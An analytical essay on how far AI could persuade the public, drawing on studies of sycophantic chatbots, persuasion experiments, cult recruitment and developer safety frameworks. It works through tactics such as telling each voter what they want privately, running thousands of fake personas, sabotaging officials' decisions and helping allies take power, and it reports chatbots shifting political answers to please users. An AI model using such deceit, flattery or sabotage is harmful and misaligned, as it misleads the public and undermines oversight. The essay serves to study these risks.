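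A simple example shows how much a candidate could gain by agreeing with each voter in private. Suppose an election is decided by three yes-or-no questions. The public is evenly split on each, and people's answers to one question don't predict their answers to the others, so there are eight equally common combinations of opinions. Voters support a candidate who agrees with them on at least two questions. Any public platform satisfies four of the eight combinations, so a candidate who has to state one gets 50% of the vote, while a candidate who privately agrees with everyone gets 100%.

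Suppose each voter then discusses one of the questions, a new motorway, with three other people. If those three are a random sample of the public, the chance that they all heard the same answer as she did is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so seven voters in eight will discover a contradiction. But people mostly discuss politics with people who agree with them. If 90% of a voter's contacts share her view of the motorway, that chance rises to 73% and only about one voter in four finds out, so this kind of deceit is easier in a divided society.

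Leaks are harder to avoid. If one voter in 100,000 published a transcript, a million conversations would produce about ten, and a journalist needs only two that conflict. The journalist could also pose as a supporter of the motorway in one conversation and an opponent in another.

After the election, the government either builds the motorway or doesn't, and half the voters see a broken promise. So private agreement may win a single vote or signature, but it can't give everyone what they thought they had been promised. It is also useless to a persuader who wants to change what people think about the motorway, because an AI that agrees with both sides only wins support for the politician.

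A more careful AI could keep to one honest platform and talk to each voter only about the parts they like. In the model, seven of the eight combinations match any given platform on at least one question, so the AI would have something welcome to tell 87.5% of voters, and voters who compared what they had been told would find no lies. But seven of the eight combinations also differ from the platform on at least one question, so a rival's AI could talk to just as many voters about the parts they dislike.

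Some chatbots already adjust their opinions to the user, though nobody has shown that they do so to win votes. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The imaginary users were identical except for their politics, which they revealed in small talk before asking a question such as whether abortion should be legal. The table shows four of the systems' answers on abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The averages cover only answers that took a position. The last two columns give the lowest and highest averages among groups of users ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

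| System | Share of answers that took no position | Lowest group average | Highest group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

GPT told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. DeepSeek usually declined to answer, but when it did, it behaved much like the imaginary politician and gave strong conservatives and strong liberals nearly opposite opinions. Gemma never took a position. Claude took one about a third of the time with strong conservatives and rarely with anyone else.

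On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held firm with every user. All six agreed with users about pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that the systems can flatter users, but their developers have chosen to restrain them on politics. A developer could change that policy without users noticing, since each user sees only their own conversation.

People may also trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did, and users consistently preferred and trusted these chatbots more. Flattery is therefore useful to anyone who wants users' loyalty, even though it is bad for the users.

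In most experiments, however, AI did not persuade people through flattery. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI tried to talk 2,193 Americans out of conspiracy theories they believed. The researchers removed possible causes of its success one at a time. The AI still persuaded people when they halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with one message that answered the person's own reasons for believing the theory. It became much less persuasive only when they told it not to use facts and arguments.

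A private conversation therefore has an advantage that doesn't depend on deceit. The persuader can find out why someone holds a view and answer that reason, which a public speech can't do for everybody. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a fixed 200-word message by the same model. If an AI gives everyone the same true facts, in whatever order suits each person, leaks and voters comparing notes would do little to make it less persuasive.

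### When people think the AI has taken a side

An AI would be in much the same position as a politician if people came to associate it with one party. For now, knowing that a message comes from an AI seems to make little difference. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI's message about a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the label had no significant effect on how persuasive they were, whatever the reader's party.

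Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*. In conversations about immigration, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. Costello and colleagues warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds and told others they were about to debate it. Neither message detectably reduced the AI's persuasive effect, but the experiment was designed to detect a halving of that effect, so a reduction of a quarter could have gone unnoticed.

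A partisan reputation does cause a loss of about that size. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources biased against their party. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of Sam Altman with Donald Trump if they were Democrats, or with Nancy Pelosi if they were Republicans. This warning cut the persuasive effect by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their opinion fell from 34% to 22%.

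People who had read the warning also wrote and argued back more, and they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. But ChatGPT was still nearly three quarters as persuasive and caused no backlash on average. Trump's endorsement of a vaccine did cause a backlash, probably because it came without arguments.

Politicians and activists are already trying to give AI a partisan reputation. Trump has called it "woke" and signed an order against "woke AI" in government, while left-wing organisers have urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The public sees a slant too. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) collected about 180,000 judgements of anonymous answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced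 the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

Recent polls suggest that this slant is not enough to put people off, because Republicans appear less hostile to AI than Democrats. In a poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Pew figures in The Washington Times (2026) show that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trust the United States to regulate AI well, though this question probably measures opinions of the Trump administration as much as opinions of AI. Both gaps are much smaller than the gap of more than 60 points between the parties in approval of Trump. Some evidence also suggests that AI can divide people less than human institutions do. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) finds that AI fact-checks could do more than traditional ones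 to stop Republicans from sharing false claims made by other Republicans.

A bigger obstacle to persuading everyone is that people will choose different AIs. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that checked news headlines, one using left-leaning sources and the other right-leaning ones. When participants could choose a chatbot after seeing examples of its sources, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

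In a separate experiment, participants used both chatbots, and the one from the other political side worked nearly as well as the one from their own. When the chatbots correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in it rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. The chatbot's politics made a noticeable difference only for true headlines that were unwelcome to the reader. People also followed the chatbots' mistakes, and trust in a true headline fell by about as much when a chatbot wrongly called it false.

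Something similar is happening outside experiments. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.67 million requests on the social network X for the chatbots Grok or Perplexity to check a claim. The people who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. When people knew which chatbot had written a fact-check, their responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. Grok may have taken on some of the reputation of its owner, Elon Musk, who is a famous partisan.

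Rival AI sources can also differ in content. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Musk's AI. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The same was true for only about half of Democrats. People who relied on different encyclopedias would start from somewhat different accounts, though the comparison doesn't measure any effect on readers.

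A partisan reputation would probably make an AI somewhat less persuasive in each conversation. The larger effect seems to be that many people would look elsewhere for information, as in Zhang's study of *Nature*.

### Who would listen for long

Chen and colleagues tested how many people would choose to talk to a chatbot by showing an advertisement on Meta's social networks that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (fewer than one in a hundred) wrote at least two statements. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If these conversations had the same five-point effect that remained after about a month in the experiment on immigration, a campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. An AI twice as persuasive would gain about 114,000, still less than 0.1 per cent of the people shown the advertisement.

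Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. That comparison depends heavily on how much of an experimental effect carries over to real life. They assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would carry over but only 1% of the advertisements', the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would bring the cost of advertisements down to about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. The people recruited through Meta also seemed less engaged in their conversations than the paid participants.

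Many people say they don't want political advice from AI. In *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans by the polling company Verasight, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. About 65% of people aged 65 and over never used chatbots to learn about politics. Older people vote more than younger ones, so AI's audience is missing many likely voters.

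Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. When the campaign used a chatbot instead of a person, people found the approach less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but they were no less willing to take part. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, so AI may reach some voters who would refuse to talk to a canvasser.

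Exposure would be much less of a problem for an AI that people already use. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users for their AI products. A company that wanted its assistant to favour a candidate would not need to advertise to get people talking to it, because they would already bring it their questions about taxes, wars and vaccines. The assistant could also wait until each person wanted to know something. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in mass persuasion, differences in exposure usually matter more than differences in how persuasive a message is. That favours the owners of popular assistants over everyone else, including campaigns with a slightly more persuasive AI.

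Such a company would still be limited, because journalists and researchers would notice if it pushed its view too openly, and users could move to a competitor. Timoneda's method makes this detection possible. But a small slant over many conversations would be harder to detect than a campaign speech.

### When opponents also have AI

Human leaders lose part of their audience to rivals, and an AI persuader would have rivals too. Whether they would cancel each other out depends on who hears them. Suppose one campaign's AI talks to 60% of voters and moves each of them 5 points towards its candidate, while the other side's AI talks to 40% and moves each of them 5 points back. If the effects simply add up, the net change in the whole electorate is

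(0.60 × 5) − (0.40 × 5) = 1 point

A campaign that reaches more people would gain even more if its AI were also more persuasive. If the first campaign's AI moved people by 7 points instead of 5, its net gain would be 2.2 points. So competition greatly reduces each side's gain, but it doesn't make the contest equal. Wealthy campaigns could afford more conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when both sides have the same AI, its supplier could decide which positions it will argue for.

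Even if the net change were zero, rival AIs could push the two sides apart if each mainly reached its own supporters. Coppock suspects that unequal exposure causes much of America's division, and the choices people made in He and colleagues' experiment suggest that AI could add to it.

People may judge better when they hear both sides together. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had AI debaters argue for opposite statements over three rounds in front of a judge. Each debater had instructions to point out flaws in the other's case, and human judges corrected their judgements through the debate. In an ordinary conversation with one chatbot, nobody is assigned to point out flaws in what it says. But a debate with a judge is a poor model of an election, in which voters choose whom to hear and can stop listening at any time.

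A rival can counter a persuasive AI without having an equally persuasive one. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning took a few seconds to read and reduced ChatGPT's effect by more than a quarter. Showing participants two contradictory transcripts might have reduced it further. Attacking the source takes much less effort than refuting its arguments, and it works against honest persuaders as well as dishonest ones.

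When one side tries hard to persuade someone, the other side can also try harder. In 2025 a writer for a prediction-market site invited its users to persuade him to settle a bet as "yes", after promising to try hard to settle it as "no". The more one side argued, pleaded and offered favours, the more the other did the same. He gave in on the last day, after users had pledged about $4,000 to charity, so the result was partly due to money. A reader objected that peer pressure doesn't provoke this kind of opposition. When people urge a friend to have a drink, each person who joins in makes others more likely to do so, and no opposing side forms.

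### One voice or many speakers

The argument from famous persuaders applies best to an AI that speaks to the public under one name. Everyone would know what it had said to everyone else, so it could not tell both sides of a dispute that it agreed with them. Rivals could attack its reputation, and people who disliked its positions or its owner could turn to another AI. It would probably still do better than a politician, because it could give more and better reasons and people might distrust it less at first. But on a question that divides the public, it would face opponents for most of the same reasons Reagan and Trump did.

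The argument applies only partly to an AI that persuades people in many private conversations. If the AI makes incompatible promises, it can't keep them all and risks exposure. It avoids that problem if it argues for one position with facts, and it can also answer each person's own objections, which no orator could do. Its reach would depend mainly on how many people talk to it, how often, and whether a rival talks to them as well. The careers of famous speakers don't show how far that reach could extend.

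The argument is weakest when an AI appears to be many separate speakers. Suppose it ran thousands of social media accounts, each with its own history, opinions and friends. Readers who rejected one could trust another. Voters who compared notes would find that different people had told them different things, which is normal. The accounts could also join conversations already under way, so nobody would need to answer an advertisement. They could create the kind of peer pressure the reader described. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked with a persuading AI alongside a second AI that could seem to be won over. People tended to follow the second AI.

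Platforms could still limit such an AI by checking that accounts belong to real people, and its rivals could run accounts of their own. Some voters would also lose from what it promoted, however many voices recommended it. But these limits differ from the one famous persuaders faced, because the public would have no single speaker to turn against. Researchers have tested single messages and conversations far more than crowds of artificial speakers, so nobody yet knows how much of the public such a crowd could persuade.

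## How much support a persuader needs in order to do harm

A persuader who can't win over the whole public may still do great harm, because few harmful plans need everyone's support. Germany's president made Hitler chancellor when most voters had just chosen other parties. The danger depends on how many people a persuader moves (breadth), how far he moves each of them (depth) and what power they hold (position). The argument from famous persuaders is only about breadth. Even if it were sound, we could learn little from it about how deeply an AI could change a few people, or who those people might be.

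### Narrow elections, small groups and single officials

George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million. If 269 of his voters had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have won. Each voter who switches sides changes the gap by two votes, so a persuader needs to switch only about half as many people as the size of the lead. If he switches some fraction of the voters he talks to, then

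share of voters he must talk to = lead / (2 × fraction who switch)

Suppose a persuader switches the votes of 5% of the people he talks to. Each switched vote narrows the gap by two, so to overturn a lead of one percentage point he must talk to 0.01 / (2 × 0.05), or 10% of voters. To overturn a lead of ten points, he would have to talk to everyone. Modest persuasion can therefore decide a close election but not a lopsided one. Even 10% of voters would be hard for a chatbot to reach, because so few people accept an invitation to talk to one.

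A small group can do harm without winning any election. Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, stood for parliament in 1990 with 24 of his followers. They all lost, and Asahara received fewer than 2,000 votes. Five years later, a few members released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, fewer than one in every 10,000 people, and most of them knew nothing of the plan.

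Lenin's Bolsheviks had the support of a larger minority, and their supporters were better placed. They won about a quarter of the vote in Russia's national election of November 1917, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries. But they had already seized the capital, where many soldiers and factory workers supported them, and in January 1918 they shut down the elected assembly after a single day. The same number of supporters spread evenly across the countryside would have helped them much less.

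Sometimes a persuader can do harm by convincing only a few officials. Around 2000, an Iraqi engineer whom intelligence agencies called Curveball told German officials that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials relied on his story, and the secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented it to the United Nations six weeks before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The engineer later admitted that he had made it up. The Bush administration had other reasons for wanting war, so his lies may not have been decisive. But he never had to persuade the public himself, because people with far more authority did.

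The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment that gives some idea of the harm a hostile AI could do if an official relied on it. In half-hour sessions, 108 people worked through realistic scenarios with 40,000 words of documents, and AI sabotage raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The experiment had no human saboteur for comparison, and participants had $30 at stake instead of a career. An official with colleagues to consult might catch more mistakes.

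### How many recruits the Unification Church kept

Some of the best figures on depth come from the Unification Church, a religious movement founded in 1954 by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. In the 1970s it became widely known in America and Europe for recruiting young people. Members spent long hours raising money and married partners Moon had chosen for them. Many parents thought only brainwashing could explain this, and some paid to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed".

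In *The making of a moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker examined whether recruits to the Unification Church had chosen to join or been brainwashed. Her figures cover about 1,000 people who attended the church's workshops in 1979. A review in The Spectator (1984) reports that 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Among everyone who had ever visited one of the church's centres, fewer than one in 200 stayed that long.

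*Psychological induction into the large-group*, a study of the church's 21-day workshop programmes, found a similar pattern. 71% of the guests left after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who stayed past the first two days but dropped out later.

These are low rates for such an intense effort. The hosts never left a guest alone and showered everyone with compliments, yet nine in ten people who had been curious enough to attend still left. The recruitment rate would presumably have been much lower among people with no interest in the church. Nobody assigned guests to workshops at random, so we can't tell how many of the 40 would have joined another demanding movement anyway. Barker thinks the church offered many recruits something they felt, or could easily come to feel, was missing from their lives.

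But 4% is a lot of people when the change is so large. These recruits reorganised their whole lives, whereas a political advertisement would be very successful if it won the votes of 4% of its viewers.

The Unification Church gained access to powerful people even though few Americans admired its leader, Sun Myung Moon. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, describes a survey from the late 1970s in which just over 1,000 Americans born between 1940 and 1952 gave their opinions of 155 people. Only 3% had not heard of Moon and only 1% admired him, the lowest figure for anyone on the list. Barker doubts that the church ever had more than a few thousand members in the West in those years. Yet in 1982 Moon's organisation founded The Washington Times, a newspaper in the American capital. In 2022, Japan's governing party found that 179 of its 379 members of parliament had had some contact with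 the church or its affiliates, though this doesn't show that the church controlled them.

An AI could hold long conversations with far more people than a church could invite for a weekend. If one in 100,000 of an assistant's 900 million users became as devoted as Moon's followers, it would have 9,000 such followers, probably more than the church had in the West. But they would be scattered and might have little in common, and a chatbot can't keep them in a house full of friendly strangers.

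AI already shows signs of affecting a few people deeply. Some users have developed strong emotional dependence or delusions after long use of chatbots, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though investigations of these incidents continue. As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to recruit these users to anything. People who were already lonely or unwell may have been more likely to use chatbots so heavily.

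Developers can train an AI to refuse to argue for dangerous causes. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never did, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. The test did not measure whether the attempts would succeed, and Google has since released newer models.

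### Would a slight advantage be enough?

Some people worry less about mass persuasion than about an AI that wins over a few capable allies. In one version of this argument, the AI would need to be only slightly more persuasive than the best humans. Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler gained control of states with human abilities, so such an AI could help an ambitious person do the same. The ally would hold the office and make the speeches, and the public might never know the AI was involved. If one ally failed, the AI could support another, and it could wait years for a crisis.

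Critics reply that societies notice and resist. Unlike a computer program, which keeps a flaw until someone repairs it, people grow suspicious when strange things happen, and those who might lose power have good reason to investigate. Many clever people already want power, so someone has probably tried any easy route to it. Lenin and Hitler may also have been lucky to live when they did, and even dictators have to work within limits that other people set.

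The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, for the same reason that lists of great persuaders are. Everyone has heard of Lenin, but many people with similar ambitions got nowhere. An AI might overcome those odds by supporting many people at once. If each of 100 allies had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

But more allies also mean more chances of discovery. If each had a 2% chance of giving the scheme away, the chance that at least one would do so is

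1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

These percentages are invented, and real attempts would not be independent, because a single leak might put everyone on guard. The calculation shows only that making more attempts doesn't automatically help the AI.

AI is already more than slightly better than expert humans at persuading people in text conversations, yet it has not taken control of any country. Persuasive ability is not enough on its own. An AI would also need a reason to seek power and the ability to pursue it for years without its developers stopping it. A politician who allied with it would also keep his existing reputation among people who dislike him, however good its advice.

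A scheme that takes years also needs allies who stay loyal for years, and most of AI's effect on policy opinions fades within months. This matters little to someone who needs a vote tomorrow. Devoted followers might stay loyal for years, but even the Unification Church kept fewer than half of its recruits as full-time members for two years.

The argument is more convincing when the ally already has power. An AI that persuaded the head of a government or a large company would not have to help anyone gain power. Boards, courts and colleagues can overrule that leader, but only if they find out in time and the leader has not already weakened them.

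### When opposition protects people

If a persuader depends on public support, his opponents can protect everyone by investigating him, organising against him and voting him out. The American senator Joseph McCarthy began accusing government officials of being Communists in February 1950. In January 1954, a Gallup poll found that 50% of Americans viewed him favourably and 29% unfavourably. Televised hearings that spring showed the public how he behaved, and by June more people disliked him than liked him. The Senate censured him in December, almost five years after his first accusations, and by then many people had lost their jobs.

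In Japan, lawyers had campaigned against the Unification Church's fundraising since the 1980s. National politicians paid little attention until July 2022, when a man who blamed the church for ruining his family murdered the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. In March 2025, a court ordered the church's Japanese organisation to dissolve. Hitler's opponents in Germany had far less time, because his government banned every other party within six months of taking office.

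To push back, people also have to notice that someone is influencing them. In another experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 1,506 people wrote about social media with help from an AI whose suggestions favoured one side. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. Most of them therefore didn't know there was anything to answer, unlike opponents of a public speech, who can answer it point by point.

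A persuader may even want opposition. In May 2016, a Russian organisation used two fake American Facebook groups to arrange rival demonstrations outside an Islamic centre in Houston, one against Islam and one in its defence. Small crowds turned up for both. People who joined the second demonstration to oppose the first were helping the organisers, who wanted a confrontation.

Division can also do damage when nobody plans it. If half a country rejects whatever the other half believes, a health agency may struggle to warn everyone about an epidemic. The spread of manipulative AI content could also erode public trust in sources of information generally. That distrust may make people harder to manipulate, but it also makes them less likely to believe accurate warnings.

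### How governments and companies define the danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This definition concerns the method of influence, so it applies whether there is one victim or a million. The report distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line in practice.

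Rules for AI developers need to identify which cases are serious enough to act on. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires companies that build general-purpose AI to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. European Partnership for Democracy (2025) quotes the definition. Three leading developers have their own documents: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table compares them.

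| Document | What it covers | Breadth, depth or position | Threshold for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" | Breadth or position | Companies decide whether the risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI | Influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate the public | Breadth | None yet |
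| Google DeepMind | Substantial changes in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Depth, and possibly position | Exploratory |
| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Position | None, but one for sabotage |

OpenAI has set risk tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons but not for manipulation. It believes monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it reasonable to address the problem through OpenAI's terms of service, since persuasion is hard to test before release.

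Monitoring should work best against large campaigns, because thousands of related accounts or messages leave a pattern. It is less likely to catch a few conversations with one official, which could look like ordinary use. OpenAI's policies may soon change again, because in August 2026 it was planning to revise its main safety framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

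Google DeepMind's threshold is closest to depth. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so add to the risk of severe harm. The company has begun to test for this. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. AI tried to manipulate participants' decisions on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. It was least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another.

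Those decisions matter to the person who makes them but affect few others, so we can learn little from the studies about whether an AI could manipulate a minister or a general. If success varies so much between subjects, a test on ordinary investors can't replace a test on officials.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for persuasion, but it has one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage because people rely on them and give them access to sensitive assets. The first concern is AI that major AI companies use heavily, since it could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence about their safety. Anthropic expects the same risk could later arise in government. Such an AI would itself hold the powerful position, and it would need to deceive only the few people who check its work. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, does cover harmful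 manipulation.

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's specifies how many people or how large an effect would count as too much, so we can't tell whether a 13-point change in policy opinions would qualify. Google DeepMind recommends against very costly security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, because it assumes the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. That assumption is reasonable for an election campaign that lasts for months, but much less safe for a private conversation with a leader who is deciding whether to start a war.
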